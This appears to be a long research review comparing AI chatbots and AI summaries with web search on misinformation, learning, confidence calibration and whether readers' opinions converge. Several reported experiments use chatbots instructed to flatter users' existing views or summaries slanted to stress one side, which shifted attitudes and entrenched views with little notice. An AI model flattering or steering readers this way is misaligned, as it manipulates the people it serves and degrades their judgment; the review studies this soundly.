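Some contested questions have a correct answer that one side disputes. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Across all the questions, chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three quarters of the time and left it unchallenged less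 often than a first page of links did. Search engines' AI summaries failed more often than links, but their results varied widely. Google's debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those it answered.

The comparison was lenient on links because NPR counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood. A page with one sound article among several false ones passed, even though a reader might open a false one. The test also did not include readers. Still, it suggests that a good chatbot can be the better starting point where reliable pages are scarce. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, described cases in which the only article refuting a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarised it.

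Other questions, such as whether voters should have to show identification, have no single correct answer. The break-even rule doesn't apply to them, because there is no accuracy to compare. Readers need the main positions and the facts behind each, and a single answer can misstate those facts. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an analysis by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact of chatbots' replies to 22 questions, found no core misinformation in replies on the more sensitive civic topics. But several chatbots described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied throughout the country.

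### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

Better answer engines give readers less reason to check and less practice at finding mistakes. Research on other tasks suggests that rare things are easier to miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people searching images for a target missed it more often the rarer it was. In one version, they missed over half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. Pooling several people's judgments raised the miss rate further, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when each person is more often wrong than right.

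Machine operators behave similarly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, although they still caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of any error. Search engines are far less reliable than that, and most of their users aren't looking for errors. In the video experiment, people turned to the assistant more with each round, before it had given any false answers. Because the false answers always came last, the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more of them if the assistant had been unreliable from the start.

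Readers can miss a larger share of errors and still end up with fewer false beliefs if the errors become rarer. Suppose an engine is wrong 15% of the time and readers accept 60% of its wrong answers. They then form nine false beliefs per hundred answers. If the error rate falls to 9%, as it did in Oumi's tests, they would have to accept every wrong answer to form as many. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people with more reliable aids make more accurate decisions overall, and that an aid can be worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%.

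Better engines can still do harm if people start using them for questions they used to handle another way. A reader who stops checking answers about film trivia should ideally keep checking medical ones, but the habit may carry over. Suppose a man looks up 20 medical questions a year on hospital websites and gets one wrong. If he switches to an engine that is wrong 9% of the time because it answered his film questions well, and he believes every answer, he will get about two wrong.

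## What people learn and how well their confidence matches it

A correct answer can still teach a reader very little. Someone who reads in an AI Overview that adults need a tetanus booster every ten years may be unable to explain why British doctors advise something else. Several teams have compared what people learn from AI-written answers and from web search, with conflicting results.

### Advice to a friend

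The largest set of experiments favoured web search over AI summaries. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants researched an everyday subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice on it. Those who learned from AI summaries felt less invested in their advice than those who used web search. Their advice was also sparser and less original, and other people were less likely to adopt it.

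The two tools may have turned up different information, so one experiment held the facts constant. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 1,979 people each typed a single query about starting a vegetable garden. Whatever they typed, the researchers gave everyone the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary readers still came away with shallower knowledge, so better facts on the web can't explain the gap. In another experiment, about healthier living, Google's links again led to deeper knowledge than its AI Overviews.

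Adding links to the summaries didn't help. An experiment with about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, but only about one in four clicked a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who was not involved, told the magazine that people could get some of the benefits of web search by following the links, but they don't naturally use the tools that way.

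Melumad and Yun judged depth from people's own reports, other people's ratings of the advice and software analysis of the text, none of which tests knowledge. A bored participant may write two lines on a subject they understand well, and Hedrih points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Self-reports can also mislead. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. The friend who wants a vegetable garden gets thinner advice either way, but it remains unclear how much of the difference came from knowledge and how much from effort in the writing.

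A smaller experiment with students had broadly similar results. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) or Google, then make and justify recommendations. The students who used ChatGPT found the work less demanding but went into less depth.

### Political facts and arguments

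Studies of political knowledge have mostly found no such gap. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) reported trials with 2,858 people in the UK, 1,147 of whom took part in the comparison with search. Those 1,147 rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either web search or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again. Their ratings on the other two topics showed how much ratings would have changed without any research.

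Researching statements with a chatbot or with search made people more inclined to believe the true ones and less inclined to believe the false ones, by almost the same amount. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20. In the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 units. Using a chatbot added 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The benefit of chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third smaller than that of search to about 50% larger.

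Luettgau and colleagues treat this as evidence of equivalence, but the interval extends beyond the range of differences they had defined in advance as negligible. The trial's results make a large disadvantage for chatbots unlikely but are compatible with a modest one.

The other 1,711 people all used GPT-4o. Some used a version that the researchers had instructed to flatter the user's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Their beliefs in true and false statements changed about as much as those of people who used the ordinary version. Perhaps people are good at ignoring a chatbot's slant, or perhaps ratings like these capture little of a chatbot's effect on its users.

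In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey asked one nationally representative sample of Americans about crime rates and another about vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help. Their learning and confidence were similar to those of Google users, but they had a better understanding of the material they had researched.

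In October 2024, Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, asked 1,463 Californian voters multiple-choice questions about one of three measures on that November's ballot. Half could consult the state's official voter guide on screen, and the other half could ask BallotBot, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that answered only from the guide. When the answer was deep in the guide, BallotBot users were right 89.4% of the time, compared with 75.7% for guide readers. When it was on the first page or two, both groups were right about 82% of the time.

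These questions were open-book, so they tested whether people could find an answer rather than whether they had learned it. About 35% of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that people had pasted in. A week later, 1,169 of the voters took a similar quiz without the guide or the bot. Both groups got about 66% right, even though BallotBot users had found more of the answers in the first quiz.

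Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, tested people's arguments and reasoning, not their knowledge of facts. With colleagues, they assigned 194 people one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. People listed arguments for and against, researched the topic with either GPT-5 mini or a search engine, then listed arguments again and explained their own position. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would do worse, but found no significant difference:

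| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Critical reasoning, out of 4 | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Self-rated learning, out of 5 | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Certainty about own opinion, out of 5 | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| Time spent with the tool | 479 seconds | 329 seconds |

The count of new arguments is a rough measure of learning, because it includes arguments that people already knew but didn't think to list the first time.

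### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in the task, in the model and in what the researchers scored:

| Study | Task | Model | Outcome | Which tool did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Learn about an everyday subject and give advice | ChatGPT, AI Overviews | Self-rated learning, quality of advice | Search |
| Stadler and colleagues | Recommend a position on sunscreen | GPT-3.5 | Depth of recommendations | Search |
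| Luettgau and colleagues | Research two political topics | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | Belief in true and false statements | No clear difference |
| Taylor and Richey | Research crime or vaccine safety | ChatGPT | Learning, confidence, comprehension | Similar, but better comprehension with ChatGPT |
| Ash and colleagues | Answer questions about a ballot measure | GPT-4o mini with the official guide | Correct answers | Chatbot at first, no difference a week later |
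| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | Research a familiar debate | GPT-5 mini | New arguments, reasoning | No clear difference |

Differences between older and newer models don't explain the pattern, although GPT-3.5 did badly and GPT-5 mini did no worse than search. The summary in the vegetable-garden experiment contained the same facts as the links, so a weak model can't have caused the gap there.

The difference in what the studies measured explains more. Someone can recognise that "adults need a tetanus booster every ten years" is American advice without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Luettgau and colleagues asked people to judge statements, and a summary efficiently supplies the facts needed for that. Melumad and Yun asked people to write advice in their own words, which takes more understanding and more willingness to write.

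Some of the BallotBot results fit this distinction. About 13% of the voters went back to their guide or chatbot during the week between the two quizzes. Those who returned to BallotBot scored about 9 points higher on the second quiz than BallotBot users who didn't. Those who returned to the guide scored no higher than other guide readers, but they justified their voting intentions about 0.8 points better on a ten-point scale. These voters chose whether to go back, so those who reread the official guide may already have been better at explaining themselves.

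The distinction between facts and explanations doesn't account for Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's result, because they also asked people to write arguments and explain a view. Their sample may have been too small. If written answers reduce the depth of people's explanations by a fifth of a standard deviation, an experiment with 194 people would detect that less than 30% of the time, compared with about 99% for one with 1,979 people. The topics were also familiar. Most people could have argued about school uniforms without any research, which left less for either tool to add.

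Time may matter too. Chatbot users in that experiment spent two and a half minutes longer on the task, perhaps because the replies were long. In the experiments by Melumad and Yun, people who read summaries spent less time than people who used links. If depth depends partly on time, the extra minutes could have hidden a disadvantage of using the chatbot. But in the UK trial, chatbot users were slightly faster and learned about as much, so they didn't need extra time to learn the political facts.

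The kind of source also affects what a written answer can add. Every answer the Californian voters needed was in one official document, so their main problem was finding it, and BallotBot helped only when the answer was hard to locate. By contrast, someone planning a vegetable garden faces dozens of websites that recommend different crops and planting dates for different climates. Comparing them is tedious, but it may also teach the gardener what the choice depends on.

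Melumad and Yun attribute the gap to the work of finding and combining sources, which a summary does for the reader. Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Easy Come, Easy Go?* that people learn most from searching when they have to process information actively. If so, better models won't close the gap on their own, because a more accurate summary takes no more work to read.

A chatbot can also require effort from its user. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 political conversations with a model they had instructed to act as a tutor and withhold final answers. More explanation in the model's replies was associated with greater gains in knowledge, but only through the user's mental engagement, which the researchers estimated from words that signal reasoning or doubt. They did not vary the explanations at random, so engaged users may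 have prompted the model to explain more. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that readers learn little from a good explanation unless they think about it.

Shallow knowledge is often enough. A man who wants to know when his next booster is due doesn't need to know the immunology. But a nurse who advises patients with different histories needs to know what the interval depends on, because a correct one-line answer about one patient may not help her advise the next.

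### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

BallotBot reduced one kind of overconfidence. Voters rated their certainty on a four-point scale after each answer, and Ash and colleagues called them overconfident when they were highly certain of a wrong answer. On the in-depth questions, the overconfidence rate was 24.8% among guide readers and 13.6 percentage points lower, or about half, among BallotBot users.

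BallotBot users were probably less overconfident because they made fewer mistakes, rather than because they were better at doubting the ones they made. Errors on the same questions fell by 13.7 points, almost exactly as much as overconfidence did, while average confidence barely moved, from 3.23 to 3.28 out of 4. If two groups feel sure of every answer, and one gets 24 questions in a hundred wrong while the other gets 11 wrong, the second group has less than half as many confident mistakes, although nobody in it is any better at telling a right answer from a wrong one. The guide readers' overconfidence rate was slightly above their error rate of 24.3%, so the two figures can't be shares of the same set of answers, and small differences between them mean little.

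The BallotBot users' calibration still improved on average, because their accuracy rose to match their confidence. But if readers feel equally sure whichever source they use, a less accurate chatbot would leave them worse calibrated than the guide would. BallotBot drew on a reliable source, and in about 11% of exchanges it replied that the information was not available. A week later, when people had to rely on memory, misplaced confidence was equally common in both groups.

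When people have only a chatbot's text to go on, they are poor judges of whether it is right. In the first set of experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read a model's answers to quiz questions and its explanations, then estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They generally overestimated the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The difficulty of the questions may have exaggerated that overconfidence, but people also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have put more confidence in the right answer about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time.

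People's doubts about the model's answers did not help them much either. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, their own answers were right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. Few had any expertise in the subjects, some of which were at professional level, so a doctor reading about vaccines would probably do better.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at picking out the correct ones. They were better at this when the wording reflected the model's confidence.

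Google's move towards fully expanded AI Overviews could therefore make readers more confident in them without helping readers notice the wrong ones. That is an extrapolation from quiz answers to search summaries, which also carry links. But Furniturewala and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with a model. A higher share of explanation in the model's replies was associated with greater confidence, even after they accounted for users' own insight, but with greater knowledge only when users were mentally engaged.

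### Confidence after a web search

Web search can also make people overestimate what they know. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) showed this in nine experiments, years before AI Overviews existed. People first rated how well they could explain everyday things, such as how a zip works. According to PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge*, some then searched online to confirm their explanation, and the researchers told the others not to. Everyone then rated their ability to answer unrelated questions without help, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. Reading about zips can't have taught them about other subjects, so the extra confidence was almost certainly unjustified. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

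To test other explanations, the researchers had both groups view the same web page. Those who had searched for it still felt more knowledgeable than those who had simply received it. According to WNYC's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are*, the effect persisted even when searches told people nothing useful, either because filters removed every relevant result or because the web couldn't answer the question, such as how wheat fields affect the weather.

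A separate team, Eliseev and Marsh (2023), replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching (*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*).

These findings complicate Melumad and Yun's case for web search. In their experiments, people who used links said they had learned more than people who read summaries, but some of that feeling may have come from searching itself. A summary reader who correctly thinks she has learned little about vegetable gardens is better calibrated than a link reader who has learned a little more but thinks he has learned a lot. The quality of the advice participants wrote is more reliable evidence because it doesn't depend on how much they thought they knew.

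It is hard to predict whether an answer engine produces the same illusion. Typing a question into one resembles a search, which would inflate confidence. But the user then receives a finished explanation, like the people in Eliseev and Marsh's experiments who only read. Those people felt less knowledgeable than the searchers. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot and search users felt they had learned about the same amount, which gives no sign of a large difference in either direction.

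Very few studies directly compare calibration between written answers and ranked results. Ash and colleagues matched people's confidence to their answers, but compared BallotBot with a single document. Steyvers and colleagues had no search group. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen measured certainty about opinions, such as whether to ban bottled water, which can't be marked right or wrong. The SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues offers a hint, since people using links and people using GPT-3.5 rated their results about equally reliable, even though GPT-3.5 misled about half of its users on the last task. Taylor and Richey found similar confidence and learning with ChatGPT and Google, but similar averages can hide differences in calibration.

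## Whether people who read the same answer come to think alike

Two groups can learn the same amount on average even if one group's members agree with each other far more than the other's. Written answers make a population think alike only if different people see much the same claims, the claims change their minds, and the changes bring their views closer together. Researchers have plenty of data on what the systems show and some good experiments on how an answer changes a reader's views, but they rely mostly on computer models to study the effect on a whole population.

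### How varied the answers are

Wright and colleagues tested 27 language models, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. Some topics were general, such as nuclear weapons and free speech, and others were people and events from 12 countries. The models produced 1.7 million responses containing 70 million claims. Each model answered once from memory and once with passages from the top 20 Google results. For comparison, the researchers also split up to 40 top Google results per topic into claims.

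Claim diversity rose over the three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest jumps in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. But no model matched the web pages. The pages averaged an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 averaged by GPT-5, the most varied model.

Retrieval raised the average effective number of claims from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements. A company that switches to a larger model for accuracy may therefore give its users a narrower range of claims.

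Retrieval also helped more with topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with topics about other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US and found more varied pages about those places. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia. For five of the eight countries they checked, the claims matched the English pages more than the pages in the local language, and none clearly showed the reverse. Someone who asks in English about another country's history is likely to get the version that English speakers tell.

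The benefit of retrieval depends on who wrote the retrieved pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's responses narrow when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. A person can also pass on a model's answer without copying its words. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write the article herself, and software that detects AI text would not flag it. Journalists who relied on Google's top results already caused the same problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

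These totals cover far more text than anyone reads. One person sees one of the 200 answers and opens one or two of the 40 pages.

Aral and colleagues measured variety within a single results page, which is closer to what one person sees. They ran the same set of about 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, eventually from simulated locations in 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million results. They converted each snippet in the ranked list, and each sentence or bullet point in the AI Overview, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $v_j$ is the list for item $j$ and there are $n$ items, then

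$$\text{variety} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \neq k}\bigl[1-\cos(v_j, v_k)\bigr]$$

The score is the average difference in meaning between pairs of items, based on a cosine that is 1 when two items have the same meaning. AI Overviews scored lower than ranked results in every subject category. Ten snippets by ten writers will differ in style as well as content, so the researchers had software paraphrase a quarter of the material, and the gap grew.

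Some of the lost variety is no loss to the reader, since an answer that leaves out a pharmacy's sales pitch also scores lower.

AI Overviews also linked more often to the thousand most visited websites and less often to smaller ones. They linked to fewer sources with high credibility ratings, fewer left-leaning sources, and more centrist and right-leaning ones. The findings on credibility and politics are less certain than those on site traffic because the ratings covered only about a fifth of the linked sites and because Aral and colleagues counted medium credibility as low.

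Because the queries stayed the same, any rise in AI answers came from Google's decisions. The sharpest change was for Covid queries, where the share answered by AI rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. These figures are rough because the set contained only 74 Covid queries, but the change shows how quickly one company can move a large population from many sources to one. The AI answers to Covid queries showed references only half the time, compared with 92% for other queries.

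### Sharing more topics while reading more widely

A less varied page doesn't necessarily narrow the range of subjects people read about. In the 38-day Washington Post trial in autumn 2024, 37,561 readers searched the same archive. Some saw an AI answer above the usual list of articles, and the rest saw only the list. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, readers who got answers took in 69% more information on the most widely read topics. Those topics reached 55% of the readers who got answers, compared with 37% of those who saw only the list.

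Yet these readers also encountered a wider range of topics. The effective number of topics per reader rose from 4.6 to 5.6, and for the audience as a whole from 44.4 to 46.4. The ten most popular topics fell from 41% to 37% of everything the audience took in. People had more in common because each saw more material, and more of it overlapped with what others saw.

The researchers counted an answer as read if it appeared on the screen, and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only articles that people opened, the widely read topics reached slightly fewer readers with AI answers (35%) than without (37%). The trial also measured topics rather than opinions, and two people may draw opposite conclusions from the same answer about immigration.

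### How far one answer moves a reader

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that measured AI Overviews) tested whether a summary changes opinions. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Some people saw only these results. Others also saw a 100-word summary of them by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told the model to stress only the benefits or only the harms.

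Readers' attitudes shifted in the direction of the summary they saw. On a scale from 1 to 6, those who saw the benefits summary were 0.38 points more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who saw the harms summary were 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries contained nothing that wasn't already on the page, and people spent about the same time on the page with or without one, so the selection and emphasis of information probably caused the shifts.

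Only the harms summary clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes further than one in the middle, by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms, but only the difference for harms was statistically significant on its own. Position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. The benefits summary had more influence on people who knew less about the subject or trusted AI more.

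Readers saw a static image of the page, so they couldn't click the links to investigate further. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided, which real AI Overviews often are not. A balanced summary might have moved people less.

Ranked results can sway opinion as well. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported experiments in which undecided voters used search results that favoured one candidate. They called the resulting shift in preferences the *search engine manipulation effect*. According to a later replication, *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, the rankings shifted voting preferences by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. In one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% noticed the bias, and their preferences shifted more, on average, than those of the other participants.

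Repetition strengthens the effect. In an experiment in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, the number of people who planned to vote for the favoured candidate was 14.3% higher after one biased search and 22.6% higher after three. An answer engine might similarly sway someone who returns with related questions, if its answers keep leaning in one direction.

The experiments don't show whether a summary or a ranking has more influence. Epstein and Robertson biased the whole ranking and studied people who hadn't made up their minds, while Xu, Dash and colleagues placed a biased summary among balanced links. But readers who went back to ranked lists would clearly still be under a shared influence.

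### When readers converge and when they become entrenched

An answer can change everyone's opinion without bringing their opinions closer together. If a thousand people all become 0.4 points less favourable to raw milk, their opinions are as far apart as before. They converge only if the people who start furthest from the answer change their opinions the most.

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let $b$ be a reader's belief on some scale, $a$ the position the answer takes, and $w$ the fraction of the distance that the reader moves towards it. The new belief is

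$$b' = b + w(a - b)$$

If everyone reads the same answer and has the same $w$, the gap between any two readers shrinks by a fraction $w$. With $w = 0.2$, two people who were five points apart end up four points apart.

But readers with different views may get different answers. Let $m$ be the average belief, and suppose each answer follows the reader's own leaning to a degree $k$, so that $a = m + k(b - m)$. A reader's distance from the average is then multiplied by

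$$1 - w(1 - k)$$

If $k$ is 0, everyone gets the same answer and their views converge. If $k$ is 1, each reader gets their own view back, and readers stay equally far apart. If $k$ is 2, each answer is twice as far from the average as the reader's view, and with $w = 0.2$ the disagreements grow by 20%.

The raw milk experiment gives a rough value for $w$. Readers of the two opposing summaries ended up 0.77 points apart. If the summaries stood at opposite ends of the six-point scale, five points apart, $w$ is about 0.15, and giving everyone the same summary would shrink disagreements by about 15%. If the summaries were less extreme, $w$ would be higher. The estimate also depends on people moving in proportion to their distance from the summary, which the researchers couldn't test because they measured attitudes only after people had read the summaries.

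Whether answers follow the reader's leaning depends partly on what the reader asks. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) or student debt relief, and then write a short essay. People used a ranked search tool, a GPT-4 chatbot that linked to its sources, or a GPT-4 chatbot that didn't. All three tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

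The researchers coded each query as supporting the person's existing view, opposing it or neutral. They then subtracted the share of opposing queries from the share of supporting ones. Someone with three supporting queries and two opposing ones would score 20%.

| | Ranked search | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net share of confirmatory queries | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Change towards own side, six-point scale | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
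| Net share of essay sentences for own side | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Extra agreement with a like-minded article, five-point scale | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions, perhaps because they wrote in full sentences, as they would to a person. One asked whether it wouldn't be better to look at greedy colleges than to argue about forgiving debt. But the difference was only about half a query per person, and neither attitudes nor essays differed between the tools. Balanced documents and a neutral prompt probably limited how far the answers could lean toward the side a question favored. Adding links made no difference.

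The last row of the table is more worrying. After their search, people read one new article that agreed with their view and one that opposed it. Chatbot users favoured the article that agreed with them by about a point more than people who had used ranked search. They seem to have become less open to the next argument against their view, though they hadn't moved further towards their own side.

The difference in queries also makes ranked search look more even-handed than it was, because people can ask a neutral question and still choose a one-sided set of pages. People who used ranked search opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds on answers that supported their view and 79 seconds on answers that opposed it. Their own side therefore got about 60% of the articles opened in ranked search and about 60% of the time spent on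 chatbot answers.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that leaned towards their existing view and gave others a chatbot that leaned against it. The experiment included 223 people, counting those who had used the neutral chatbot in the first experiment.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net share of confirmatory queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
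| Change towards own side | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Net share of essay sentences for own side | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with a like-minded article | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The agreeing chatbot nearly tripled the net share of confirmatory queries. Its users' attitudes shifted slightly further towards their own side, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They rated it as hardly more biased than the neutral chatbot, while users of the opposing chatbot did notice a slant. A company that relies on complaints to detect bias would therefore tend to miss bias that reinforces users' existing views.

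People who used the opposing chatbot wrote more balanced essays, but their attitudes didn't change. People's writing can change more than their opinions do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a study in which participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of AI raised the share of neutral essays by 68.9%. Anyone who judged public opinion by those essays would overestimate how much people agreed.

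These results suggest that people with firm views become more entrenched, rather than coming to think alike, when the system adapts its answers to those views. But the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues found little effect from a chatbot that flattered its users' views. That trial measured belief in factual statements, and people may give up a false statistic more easily than a position on health care.

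A single answer can also change some people's minds and make others surer of what they already think. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people gave their views before and after seeing an AI's response. In 21.0% of cases they switched to the AI's side, and in 28.7% the AI agreed with them and they became surer. In 22.1% they didn't change at all. On fact-checking questions, more beliefs ended up at the extremes of the scale. If everyone gets the same answer, people who switch to it bring the group's views closer together, but if answers match what each person already thinks, people become surer and their views move further apart.

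*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar contrast in simulated group discussions. A neutral model changed opinions the least and pulled like-minded groups away from extreme views. A model that knew the user's profile had the strongest effect.

Readers are therefore most likely to come to think alike on questions such as how often to get a tetanus booster. Few people already have an opinion, they ask in similar words, and the engine gives most of them much the same answer. Readers are more likely to become entrenched in their existing views on a question such as whether schools should require vaccination, especially if the conversation is long or the system remembers earlier ones. Google's redesign makes both outcomes possible in one search, because many users start from a similar AI Overview and then ask different follow-up questions.

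### Models of a whole population

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, described how a society could forget ideas that nobody had tried to suppress. His simulation represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In it, 25 people repeatedly choose between paying full price for a sample from the whole curve and paying less for a sample from an AI that leaves out the tails. Public knowledge is an estimate of the whole curve based on the latest 100 samples.

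People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth. If everyone uses the AI, rare ideas become more valuable, so some people should go back to looking for them. Whether they do depends on how quickly they notice and how much cheaper the AI is. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge covers the full range of what there is to know.

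Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth after nine generations, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The gap was 0.09 when the AI cost the same as full research, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half price.

These results depend heavily on how much the AI leaves out. In the default version, it leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which would be about 45% of a normal distribution. When Peterson moved the limit to two standard deviations, which would exclude about 5%, the effect was minimal. Without new generations, the tails became thinner but the loss didn't get worse over time.

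Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims, which counts against the assumption that the range of ideas is fixed or shrinking. But every model covered less than the web pages did, which supports a milder version of Peterson's concern. Peterson also assumes that people who do full research reach the rare ideas, but someone who opens only the top search result may not.

Another model, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, starts from the effort people make to learn things. When a gardener works out which tomatoes survive in her soil, she solves her own problem and may also add a little to what other gardeners know. If an AI gives her a recommendation for her garden, she no longer needs to do the work, and the others lose what she might have added. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of this kind of model, accepts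 that the risk is real but points out that the prediction of collapse depends on how much AI's help reduces people's effort, which nobody measured for the model. It also points out that the prediction assumes AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly doubtful.

People who check some of what they copy can prevent part of the damage. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn from an AI that tracked the population's average. Copying took little effort but left the population no better off, because copiers add no new information. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. The population did benefit when people could override the AI and relearn for themselves after a copied belief failed.

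A designer might instead give people separate answers. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) reports simulations in which 60 people could see an AI's prediction about whether something was credible. With one shared prediction that was right 85% of the time, a mixed crowd of sceptical and trusting users was also right 85% of the time. When each person got an independent prediction of the same quality, the crowd's accuracy rose to 99%. But answers from the same model to the same question tend to repeat the same errors, so rewording the answer for each user would achieve much less.

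### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) added a feedback loop in which the AI also learns from its users. In their model, many people estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone takes a noisy measurement, combines it with their earlier ones and with the AI's latest report, and tells the AI the result. The AI then combines everyone's beliefs and reports back.

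People go wrong because they treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They count the same evidence twice and send the inflated belief back to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else. Suppose there are $N - 1$ people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's report a weight of $\lambda_2$. The group locks in a false estimate when

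$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which existing confidence is multiplied each time it passes through the AI and back. When it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount of evidence, so early errors outweigh anything people learn later. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cause this, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Below 1, the group converges on the truth, so agreement alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

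The theorem shows that the final estimate will be "false" only in the sense that it will not be exactly right. The model assumes independent, unbiased measurements, so in a large group early errors mostly cancel out and the estimate could be very close. The greater danger is that people become certain and stop correcting the estimate, which makes any early bias they share permanent.

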